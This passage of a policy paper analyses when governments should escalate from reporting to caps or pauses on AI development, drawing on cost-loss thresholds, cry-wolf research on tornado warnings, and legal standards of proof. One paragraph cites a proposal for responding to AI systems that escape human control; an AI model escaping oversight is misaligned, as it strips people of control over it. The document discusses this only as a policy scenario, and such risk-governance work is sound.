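Squared losses penalize overshooting a target and falling short of it by the same amount equally. That may be reasonable for inflation, but slowing AI progress too much mainly delays benefits, while slowing it too little could cause permanent harm. Onatski and Stock also warn that squared losses may misrepresent the preferences of a policymaker who cares far more about extreme outcomes than small misses.

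In the earlier example of a 14-point gap, suppose each unit of the cap lowers the pace by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, with equal probability. If the effect were known to be 1 point per unit, the best dose would be 14 units. Brainard's formula reduces this to 11.2 to account for the uncertainty. But if overshooting is only a tenth as bad as falling short by the same amount, the best dose is 19.2 units. In this example, uncertainty about the cap's effect is a reason for a stronger response whenever overshooting is less than a third as bad as falling short by the same amount.

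People who agree about how caps work could still disagree about whether uncertainty calls for a weaker response if they weigh delayed benefits differently. Levin and Williams (2003) find that uncertainty about these weights can reverse Brainard's result and make the best monetary policy more aggressive.

Brainard's result does not hold on the illustrative ladder either, because the expected total depends on the average share of the loss that a rung averts, not on how much that share might vary. A cap with an even chance of averting 20% or 90% of the loss has the same 10% threshold as one that is certain to avert 55%. Uncertainty about the cap still matters if it lowers the average, as a chance of backfiring does, or if officials can learn how well the cap works before deciding whether to pause.

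Some measures may also do nothing when they are weak. A cap that permits larger training runs than any company is planning does not slow anyone. A government that loosened its cap to be cautious could pay for inspections and enforcement without reducing the danger.

When danger depends on crossing a threshold, greater uncertainty about the feedback can either raise or lower the probability of danger. Suppose danger means that *r* exceeds 1, and *r* follows a bell curve. If the best estimate is 0.7, raising the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the probability of danger from 7% to 23%, which changes the best rung on the ladder from auditors to the cap. If the best estimate is 1.2, the same increase in uncertainty lowers the probability from 84% to 69%.

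Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all above 1, so greater doubt about them would make the dangerous state look less likely. The same doubt could still justify a stronger response if it increased the loss *L* by making extremely rapid acceleration more plausible.

Finally, squared losses grow without limit, but the loss from a permanent catastrophe is limited because it can happen only once. In the feedback example with an *s* of 4, suppose that next period's loss cannot exceed a fixed maximum. Leaving the present gap alone for one period causes a loss of *x²*. If the maximum is less than about four times that loss, the best reduction falls from 0.75x to 0.33x. Making the fivefold outcome less harmful would then require too large a reduction to be worthwhile, so the government should reduce only the immediate harm.

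With a higher maximum, 0.75x is best again, but a compromise could still be a mistake. If the maximum is five times *x²*, removing half the gap costs more than twice as much as removing a third, yet the worst outcome is just as bad. An AI catastrophe would presumably be many times worse than the harm AI does today, which favours the larger response. But a government that compromised because it was unsure could pay for a stricter measure without making the catastrophe less severe.

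## What false alarms do to later warnings

With the indicator described earlier, about three-quarters of the caps imposed under the ladder's thresholds would be unnecessary. The thresholds account for the immediate harm from each unnecessary cap, but not the later harm if fewer people believe the next warning. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's response to warnings caused by earlier false alarms. Most of the evidence for it comes from weather warnings, especially tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue many tornado warnings and about three-quarters are false.

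### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the effect of false alarms in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his experiments, he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat and later threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heart rate, were weaker the second time. This shows that a cancelled threat can make the next one less frightening, but it doesn't show that people will take fewer precautions.

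LeClerc and Joslyn tested precautions directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes the design. The researchers asked 354 psychology students to act as a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. Some of the students received advice from a computer aid.

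When the aid followed the best threshold, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%). Another group received more cautious advice, and 38 of the 56 recommendations were false alarms (68%). Students in this second group trusted the forecasts less, were less likely to follow the advice and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn describe the effect as moderate.

The cautious aid gave 11 more recommendations, and two more of its recommendations were right. If the nights were otherwise the same, following the extra advice would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000, a net loss of $1,000. That small loss suggests that students lost money mainly by ignoring good advice.

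LeClerc and Joslyn found that a slightly lower false alarm rate had no significant effect on compliance or decision quality, and that a very low rate made decisions worse. An aid that rarely gives a false alarm will usually miss more freezes.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) examined whether the wording of a warning matters. In each of 100 rounds, participants could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or take the risk. Protection cost 25 tokens for some participants and 75 for others. Participants saw only the probability of the loss, only a recommendation, both, or neither. Each of the eight groups had 30 people.

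Recommendations worked well when they told people to do what already made sense without a forecast. They worked less well when they called for a departure from that default, which Bolton and Katok attribute to a stronger cry-wolf effect. A bare recommendation sounds certain, so people are more likely to see a false alarm as a mistake. The second result is more relevant to a cap on AI development because a cap would be a departure from the default.

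### Storms and evacuations

Evidence from real emergencies is less consistent. In 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team interviewed 271 residents of two South Carolina towns within two weeks of Fran. Dow (1998) reported in *Crying Wolf* that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran. About three-quarters made the same choice both times, and few of those who said they would not leave for a future hurricane blamed the false alarms.

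Dow concluded that the earlier false alarm had played only a minor role. However, Fran was the stronger storm, so evacuations might have risen even more without the false alarm. The interviews also showed that officials had little credibility. Only about 6% to 8% of residents ranked the governor's office as the most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. People may therefore keep responding to a hazard after they stop relying on the officials who warn them about it.

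Tornado records show a larger effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false. A ratio one standard deviation higher increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%, with other factors held constant. The study measured the outcome that matters most, but not what people did when they heard the warning.

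In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who considered the tornado warning system inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves. Respondents' views of the system's accuracy partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes in their area. The study's weakness is that respondents were reacting to a hypothetical warning.

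For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone, within weeks of 17 weather events, about what they had actually done. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, were about 39% lower.

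People did not seem to know the false alarm ratio they were apparently responding to. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. The official ratio did not predict these ratings once other factors were included, and the ratings did not predict behaviour. Trainor and colleagues therefore could not explain how false alarms had changed what people did, and they urged caution. Only 11% of the households they tried to contact took part.

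In four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a past warning, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Respondents also reported feeling much more relief and gratitude after the false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger.

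### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ripberger and colleagues studied perceived accuracy, while Simmons and Sutter used official records. Trainor and colleagues measured both and found little relationship between them, as did Lim and colleagues. Lim's respondents estimated an average false-alarm ratio of 39%, when the actual figure was about 87%. A study of perceived false alarms therefore cannot be used to predict what would happen if forecasters issued fewer false alarms.

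People in Lim and colleagues' surveys who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act, but those perceptions may not have caused them to act. Someone who follows every warning closely will notice more false alarms and may also be quicker to take shelter.

The conflict over the actual false-alarm ratio is harder to resolve. A rough calculation from Lim and colleagues' significance levels shows that an effect as large as Trainor and colleagues' would fall outside their margin of error, so chance is unlikely to explain the conflict. The range of ratios in the sample might explain it. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. If people stop adjusting once nearly all warnings are false, surveys in such places would find little effect. The studies also used different sampling and questions, and counties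 with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that neither study measured.

Laboratory participants learn the outcome of every decision immediately and have little other information. Residents can watch the sky, check the television or ask a neighbour, which may protect them from the cry-wolf effect because they do not have to rely on a single source. Summaries of the research can also confuse readers. Lim and colleagues list LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment as evidence against an effect, which fits the group that received slightly fewer false alarms but not the group that received more.

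What people count as a false alarm matters too. In 2007, Lindsey Barnes and colleagues argued that dividing warnings into hits and false alarms hides close calls, such as a tornado that touches down just outside the warned area, and proposed a continuum of accuracy instead. Trainor and colleagues' interviews support the distinction. About 41% of respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted, and 35% as a warning without good cause. However, the definition people gave did not predict whether they took protective action.

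Together, the studies make it likely that false alarms sometimes weaken later responses, but the effect is not consistently large. None of the field studies estimates how much one additional false alarm changes later responses, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to act.

### Adding credibility to the threshold

Suppose each false alarm causes a further loss *K* by weakening responses to later warnings. The government bears this loss only if the dangerous state is absent. A step up the ladder with an extra cost ΔC that averts an extra loss ΔB in the dangerous state is then worthwhile when

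p > (ΔC + K) / (ΔB + K)

If *K* is 50, the cap's threshold rises from 10% to (35 + 50)/(350 + 50), or 21%. Starting from a 2% prior, the government would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 instead of 5.4.

With the earlier indicator, this stricter rule would reduce the chance of an unnecessary cap in the safe state from 3.2% to 1.1%. But it would also reduce the chance of detecting the dangerous state from 56% to 39%, and more than half of the caps would still be unnecessary.

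Whether 50 is reasonable depends on how likely the government is to need its credibility later. The loss *K* is the chance of a real danger later, times the share of the response that the false alarm destroys, times 315, the loss from a missed warning for the cap.

| Chance of a real danger later | Share of the later response lost | Loss *K* | Threshold for the cap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10% | 3 | 11% |
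| 10% | 50% | 16 | 14% |
| 10% | 100% | 32 | 17% |
| 30% | 50% | 47 | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 79 | 27% |

A threshold of 21% is therefore justified only if there is a substantial chance of later danger and a false alarm would severely damage the government's credibility. If the chance of later danger is only 10%, even a government that would permanently lose all credibility after a false alarm should impose the cap at 17%. Most of the weather studies found more moderate effects, which would justify a much smaller adjustment.

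Missed warnings can also damage credibility. If failing to impose a cap in the dangerous state also caused a loss of trust valued at 50, the threshold would fall from 21% to 19%. A false alarm could even be useful as a drill. If an unnecessary cap left behind inspection methods worth 10 and did not harm credibility, the threshold would be about 7%.

The adjustment also depends on which rungs people regard as alarms. If sending in auditors put the same 50 at risk as imposing a cap, auditors would no longer be the best choice at any probability. The government should then stay at reporting until the probability reached 16% and go straight to the cap. Routine audits would avoid this problem because the auditors' arrival would not signal an emergency. The adjustment for a pause depends on how much more a false pause would damage credibility than a false cap. If the difference were 50, the threshold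 for a pause would rise from 53% to 60%.

American tornado forecasters have made a similar adjustment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they raised their threshold for warnings, which reduced false alarms but caused them to miss more storms. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that such a change has little effect on the total number of deaths, because the lives saved by fewer false alarms would roughly equal those lost to shorter warning times.

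False alarms also waste time, even when they do not affect trust. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, time worth $2.7 billion annually. On the ladder, the cost of the cap already includes such direct losses, so *K* should cover only the damage to later responses.

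Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, notes that officials who overestimate the cry-wolf effect may be tempted to play down a threat or delay a warning because they worry that the public will tire of the message. A government could therefore fail to warn people of a real danger in time because it was protecting its credibility for a later one that might never arrive.

### Officials and companies as the audience

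AI companies would have to obey a legal cap whether or not they believed the warning behind it, whereas households can decide for themselves whether to act on a tornado warning. The cry-wolf effect would therefore mainly affect the people who decide whether to impose the cap, including ministers, legislators and judges, and the foreign governments whose cooperation the cap might need. After a false alarm, companies could still share less information or challenge the next order in court. Unlike households, they may also profit from persuading others that a warning was false.

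This audience would have far fewer warnings to learn from. The average county in Lim and colleagues' data had about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. An AI agency might issue one or two in a decade, and nobody knows what share of such warnings should turn out to be true. If three-quarters of a well-run agency's alarms were false, there would be about a 40% chance that its first three were all false, and observers could easily mistake such a run for incompetence.

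Some loss of trust after false alarms would be rational. Suppose legislators think an agency is equally likely to be good, with half of its alarms real, or poor, with a tenth of them real. They should give its first alarm a 30% chance of being real. If that alarm is false, the chance for the second falls to 24%, and if the second is also false, the chance for the third falls to 19%. That is still above the original 10% threshold for a cap, but below the credibility-adjusted threshold of 21%.

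In a few historical cases, the people receiving the warnings were experts and officials. In May 1973, Israel's military chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a partial mobilization because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had considered war unlikely, and no attack came. That autumn Zeira again considered war unlikely, and Israel did not call up most of its reserves until 6 October, the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

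The false alarm in May probably made Zeira's later reassurance more persuasive. But Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles, so Israel might have been surprised even without the false alarm. In an AI agency, one false alarm could give more influence to the advisers who opposed raising it, even if their reasons were poor.

The swine flu programme of 1976 shows how a government's response can damage its credibility. After an outbreak killed one soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but no epidemic followed. The government suspended the programme in December after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition that can cause paralysis. The programme became a standard example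 of official overreaction, but the government still organised another mass vaccination against a new flu strain in 2009.

People also cite earlier warnings about AI as false alarms. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have since used the episode to argue that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies trained such systems anyway, and the catastrophe some signatories feared did not happen.

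Neither is a clear false alarm about self-acceleration. OpenAI described its decision as a precaution, and the letter gave no date or probability to check it against. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is closer to an official false alarm, but it concerned safeguards against misuse. These cases may still affect how officials receive the next warning, because people do not necessarily separate one kind of AI danger from another, though no study has measured whether they do.

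### What protects credibility

The best-supported remedy is to state the probability. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, stating the chance of a freeze improved both compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. Bolton and Katok found that giving a probability together with a recommendation provided most of the benefits of each. In a 2023 study of the American tornado warning system, Ugarov estimated that warnings with probabilities would reduce expected deaths. People would probably spend more time sheltering in total, but they would lose less by it because they would make better decisions about when to shelter.

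An agency that recommended a cap could therefore say that it put the chance of danger at 25% and expected about three in four such warnings to be false. If legislators accepted this in advance, one false alarm would give them little reason to trust the agency less. Persuading them would be difficult because the agency would have no record of past forecasts. It could build a partial record by publishing shorter-term forecasts, such as how fast models will improve over the next six months.

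Explaining a cancelled warning may plausibly help, but the evidence is less direct. Trainor and colleagues note that the United States has no official mechanism for telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why, and their interviews suggest that people care whether a warning was justified. None of these studies tested whether an explanation afterwards restores trust. Bolton and Katok tested a general explanation of how an adviser arrives at its recommendations, and found little evidence that it could replace stating the probability.

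A useful explanation would have to show what officials knew when they acted. After imposing a cap that proved unnecessary, an agency could publish the measurements it relied on, the probability it assigned to self-acceleration at the time and the evidence that later changed its mind. This would be hard if most of the evidence came from confidential company data. Independent auditors with access to the data could confirm that the warning had been reasonable, provided they had not recommended the cap themselves.

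Officials can also limit what they commit to when they raise the alarm. In their 1978 review of the swine flu programme, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised the government for committing to vaccinate people when it decided to produce the vaccine. It could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. A government worried about AI could similarly draft the rules for a cap and train inspectors before deciding whether to impose it. It would then have less to retract if the danger proved unreal.

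## Evidence strength or potential stakes

If an agency recommends a cap because it sees a 25% chance of danger, some people will object that 25% is far too little proof to restrict an industry. Others will object that proof hardly matters when the possible loss is so large.

The first group wants officials to restrict AI in proportion to the strength of the evidence of danger. Under this evidence rule, each level of restriction requires a certain probability of harm, however large the loss would be. The second group wants a stakes rule, under which the level of restriction depends on how large the loss would be, whatever its probability, as long as the danger is credible.

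### Expected loss depends on the product

The cost-loss model supports neither rule. A step up the ladder pays when the probability *p* exceeds the step's extra cost divided by the extra loss it averts. Multiplying both sides by *L* gives

pL > (C_k − C_{k−1}) / (e_k − e_{k−1})

The right-hand side contains only the costs and effects of the rungs. The best rung therefore depends on the product *pL*, the expected loss if the government does nothing. On the illustrative ladder, reporting becomes worthwhile when *pL* reaches 20, auditors at 26.7, the cap at 100 and a pause at 533.

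The table compares the rules on four warnings. The evidence rule uses the ladder's usual thresholds, which assume a loss of 1,000. The stakes rule uses the thresholds that would be right if every warning had a 6% chance of being real.

| Warning | Expected loss (*pL*) | Best rung | Evidence rule | Stakes rule |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 6% chance of losing 1,000 | 60 | Auditors | Auditors | Auditors |
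| 0.06% chance of losing 100,000 | 60 | Auditors | No action | Pause |
| 60% chance of losing 1,000 | 600 | Pause | Pause | Auditors |
| 6% chance of losing 10,000 | 600 | Pause | Auditors | Pause |

Some of these mistakes greatly increase the expected total. When *pL* is 600, choosing auditors gives an expected total of 485, compared with 290 for a pause. Pausing in response to the 0.06% warning gives 209, compared with 53 for auditors.

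The 6% and 0.06% warnings with the same *pL* call for the same rung, but they would feel very different to the officials who acted on them. Escalating on 6% warnings would produce about 16 false alarms for each real danger, compared with about 1,700 for 0.06% warnings.

An agency could also learn whether its 6% estimates were reasonable. About three in 50 such warnings should be real, so 50 false alarms in a row would suggest that the estimates were too high. If the estimates were 0.06%, the agency would learn almost nothing from the same run, because it would be the normal result even if the true figure were ten times higher or lower.

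Small errors in the estimated probability also matter more when the probability is tiny. If the true probability is 7% instead of 6%, auditors are still the best choice, but if it is 1.06% instead of 0.06%, the expected loss is 1,060 and the government should pause. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event to within a percentage point, so multiplying probability by loss is least reliable in such cases.

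### The case for requiring evidence

Legal systems usually demand more proof for more intrusive measures. In the United States, a police officer can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause to make an arrest. A state that wants to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital needs clear and convincing evidence, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. By analogy, a government should need less proof to send in auditors than to impose a pause.

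The ladder's thresholds already follow this pattern, because the stricter rungs cost more relative to the extra loss they prevent. The cost-loss model can also produce a standard of proof for criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, as William Blackstone's maxim suggests, a court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

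Criminal law departs from the model in one respect, because it requires the same standard of proof for murder as for theft. One justification is that a wrongful murder conviction also does more harm, since the sentence is longer. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI, where a pause may do the same harm whether the danger is moderate or extreme.

In English child-protection cases, a court can act on a real possibility of future harm, and the graver the harm, the smaller that possibility can be. But the court must first find that the facts behind the prediction are more likely true than not, however serious those facts are. A government could apply the same two standards to AI. It would first have to establish that a company's models were improving twice as fast as before, but could then act on a modest chance that an intelligence explosion would follow.

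Many constitutional courts also review whether a restriction is proportionate. They typically ask whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it would help, whether a milder measure would work as well and whether the benefit justifies the burden. At a 30% probability of danger, the ladder's pause could pass the first three tests. It could pass the third because the cap, which is milder, averts less of the loss. It would fail the fourth because moving from the cap to a pause costs 160 and averts an expected loss of only 90.

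In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed a search of personal records that police had carried out after the September 11 attacks to find possible terrorists. The court accepted that a graver threat can justify acting at a lower probability. However, it held that acting still requires concrete facts that point to a danger, however grave the threat, and that a general fear of terrorism was not enough.

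Requiring evidence also protects against exaggeration, because a probability cannot exceed 100% but someone can claim a loss of any size. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 does not justify even mandatory reporting. Someone who wanted a pause could either gather the large amount of evidence needed to raise that probability above 53% or simply claim that the loss was 60,000. In the extreme case, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity in a standard safety assessment appear infinite.

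Companies have the opposite incentive. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn that limits on risk would encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest asking different people to estimate each step on the way to a harm, which would make it harder for one person to control the result.

Governments have also used grave threats to justify abuses. In 1942, the United States began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, citing the danger of espionage and sabotage. In 1944, the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's exclusion from his home area. Four decades later, a federal court overturned his conviction because the government had withheld information that contradicted its claims. A standard of proof would have helped only if judges had seen the evidence and been willing to question it. *The first 72 hours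 after a frontier AI incident* proposes that officials define their emergency powers, and the conditions for using them, before a crisis. It also recommends that they cite a specific risk to justify any secrecy and submit that secrecy to later review.

### The case for acting on the stakes

The best-known legal rule that counts stakes comes from an accident in New York Harbor. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was negligent after the barge broke loose. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* of a breakaway, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if he fails to take precautions when

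B < PL

Under the cost-loss model, a precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. A barge owner judged by this rule could not escape liability by pointing out that nobody had proved the barge would break loose.

Critics object that the formula ignores alternatives, such as a less burdensome precaution or giving up the activity. Comparing each rung with the next mostly solves this problem. The legal scholar Christopher Brett Jaeger found that ordinary people give more weight to the expected harm, and less to the burden of precautions, than the formula prescribes. If people judge AI policy the same way, the public may support stricter measures than expected loss justifies.

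Hand applied similar reasoning to political speech in 1950, when he upheld the convictions of 11 Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. He wrote that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies restricting speech. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted this test the next year in *Dennis v. United States*, and added that a government does not have to wait until a coup is about to begin.

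The case also shows how the test can fail, because a danger as grave as the overthrow of the government looks large even when heavily discounted for its improbability. Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that the record contained no evidence of the strength of the defendants and their followers. In 1969 the Supreme Court replaced the test with a stricter one, under which a state can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. That standard suits speech because police can often step in once violence is close, but it would suit AI less well if an intelligence explosion left little time between clear evidence and serious harm.

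The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, described this problem in January 2025 as an "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. But if they wait for stronger evidence, AI may advance so quickly that they are unprepared or can no longer prevent harm. The evidence rule addresses only the danger of acting too early.

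Evidence may also be weak because nobody has looked for it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) points out that AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it causes harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. If restrictions depended only on the strength of the evidence, a company could avoid them by not measuring how much its AI systems speed up research.

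### The weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose you know that one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, but you don't know the mixture in a second urn. You might put the chance of drawing a white ball at one half for both, but you have much more evidence for that figure for the first.

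An official's estimate of a 55% chance of danger could come from years of audited data or from one disputed report. If the government had to make one final choice, it should pause in either case, because 55% is above the 53% threshold. The weight of the evidence matters if the government can learn more before deciding.

Suppose the 55% probability comes from the disputed report, and the government can impose a cap while it runs the earlier test, which has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. A positive result would raise the probability to 91% and justify a pause. A negative result would lower it to 21%, and the government should keep the cap. If the cost of using the cap during the test is negligible, this plan has an expected total of 233, compared with 283 for pausing immediately. Pausing immediately is better only if waiting for the test would reduce the share of the loss that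 a pause averts from 85% to less than about 74%.

If the 55% already reflected years of audited data, another test might barely change it. The government would then gain little by waiting and should pause.

Limited evidence can therefore justify measurement without justifying a pause. Once officials have run every useful test, more measurement is worth nothing, even if the probability of self-acceleration hasn't changed. Keynes found it hard to say how the weight of evidence should affect decisions. The value of information provides a partial answer, but it depends on whether officials can get better evidence as well as on how little they have now.

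### How AI proposals combine evidence and severity

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which use what a model can do as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Most companies' safety policies do not multiply probability by loss. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the framework gives no probabilities for specific risks. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds can become too strict if companies consider only whether a model could cause large-scale harm and not how likely that is.

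**Risk thresholds.** Koessler and colleagues propose limits that state both the likelihood and severity of harm, like those used in other industries. For example, British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They think AI companies should use such limits to help set capability thresholds but should not base decisions on them alone, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

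Even industries with much better data disagree about acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some regulators also give severity more weight than an expected-loss calculation would. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less likely. If the ladder followed that rule, doubling *L* would cut the cap's threshold from 10% to 2.5%, rather than to 5%.

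**A trigger based on evidence alone.** *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success. It doesn't set a numerical limit for biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check the estimates. Instead, it specifies what experts would need to measure before setting one.

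One proposal treats the harm from automated AI research as impossible to model at present. Its threshold therefore leaves out severity and requires AI to make progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. That minimum produces one extra year of normal progress, the same as Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace for a year. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's pace was 2.66 times the trend, so the model did not cross the proposed threshold.

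Outsiders can check the arithmetic behind this trigger, which is an advantage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds should be specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same conclusion. But the trigger could come very late. If benchmark scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of software quality, progress in Chan and colleagues' 17-month projection would not average five times today's pace over three months until less than two weeks before the end. If today's pace is already twice the earlier trend, the trigger would come about 13.5 months in. Anterola and colleagues present the trigger as a minimum that all companies should accept, and it comes too late to be the only trigger for a cap.

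*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes closest to a rule for grading responses by the stakes. It proposes three classes of response to AI systems that escape human control. These range from closer monitoring to shutting down power and industrial production to prevent an existential disaster, even if the shutdown is catastrophic. The paper does not address how officials would detect and verify such an incident. This omission matters most for the strictest class, because a false alarm could lead a government to cause a catastrophe by shutting down the power supply.

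Gomez and colleagues combine evidence and severity to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. Officials first consider how confident they are that AI was a cause. They then assess the harm, including whether it could spread across borders and whether it is irreversible. Based on these assessments, they escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it.

A few events trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that a developer who discovers a theft is unlikely to see what the thieves do next, and that by the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene. They consider early escalation justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without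 action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm, so potential severity is not enough by itself.

When Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents, it escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. It discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Considering expected loss might have supported an alert or further investigation, since the harm could have been severe and an inquiry would have been cheap. The framework also has trouble with gradual harms that have no clear beginning, which could include AI self-acceleration. For these, Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring for abnormal changes in rate.

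*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines how well decision-makers need to understand a system. It distinguishes systems that people can test fully, systems they can test only in part, future systems that resemble existing ones, and systems without precedent. An intelligence explosion probably belongs in the last group, where the evidence is mainly theory and analogy. Barrett and colleagues recommend that officials design decisions about such systems to increase understanding, for example by allowing development in stages.

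Barrett and colleagues also expect high-stakes decisions to need more detailed justification. This seems to conflict with the Hand formula, in which higher stakes lower the probability needed to act. The two are compatible if the government must justify inaction as thoroughly as restriction. If it must justify only restriction, a demand for better understanding becomes a reason to wait, however dangerous waiting may be. They have not yet tested whether real decision-makers can meet their standard.

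### Adding reversibility

Gomez and colleagues count irreversible harm as a reason to escalate, and Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin for such harm. Neither gives similar weight to whether a government can reverse its own response. A combined rule should include both factors, because delay is more dangerous when the harm is irreversible, and a response to a false alarm does less damage if the government can undo it.

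Let *f* be the share of a step's extra cost that society bears if the danger turns out to be unreal. If the full cost applies when the danger is real, the step pays when

p × extra loss averted > extra cost × (p + (1 − p)f)

For the 6% warning, replacing auditors with a cap averts an expected loss of 21 and costs up to 35, so the cap is worthwhile if *f* is below 57%. For the 0.06% warning, *f* must be below 60%. A pause is much harder to justify, because *f* would have to be below about 6% for the 6% warning and 11% for the 0.06% warning. A government would have to lift the pause almost immediately after a false alarm, and the pause would have to do hardly any lasting damage.

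Officials may be wrong about how easily they can lift a measure. The government restored access to Claude Fable 5 within three weeks, but the order's legal effects lasted longer. Suppose officials facing the 6% warning think a false alarm would incur either a quarter or all of the cap's extra cost. They should impose the cap only if they are at least 57% confident that the lower figure is right.

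A temporary cap might never end if no evidence could persuade the government that the danger isn't real. Officials should therefore state in advance which findings would lead them to lift it, and set an expiry date in case none appear. Suppose the government imposes a cap when the probability of danger is 6%, because it expects to learn whether the danger is real a quarter of the way through. If nothing has changed by then, keeping the cap for the remaining time would cost about 26. Even if lifting it would forfeit the whole benefit, keeping it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 7.5%. The government should let the cap expire and go back to auditors, unless it has good reason to expect an answer soon.

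## Weak, strong and catastrophic precautionary principles

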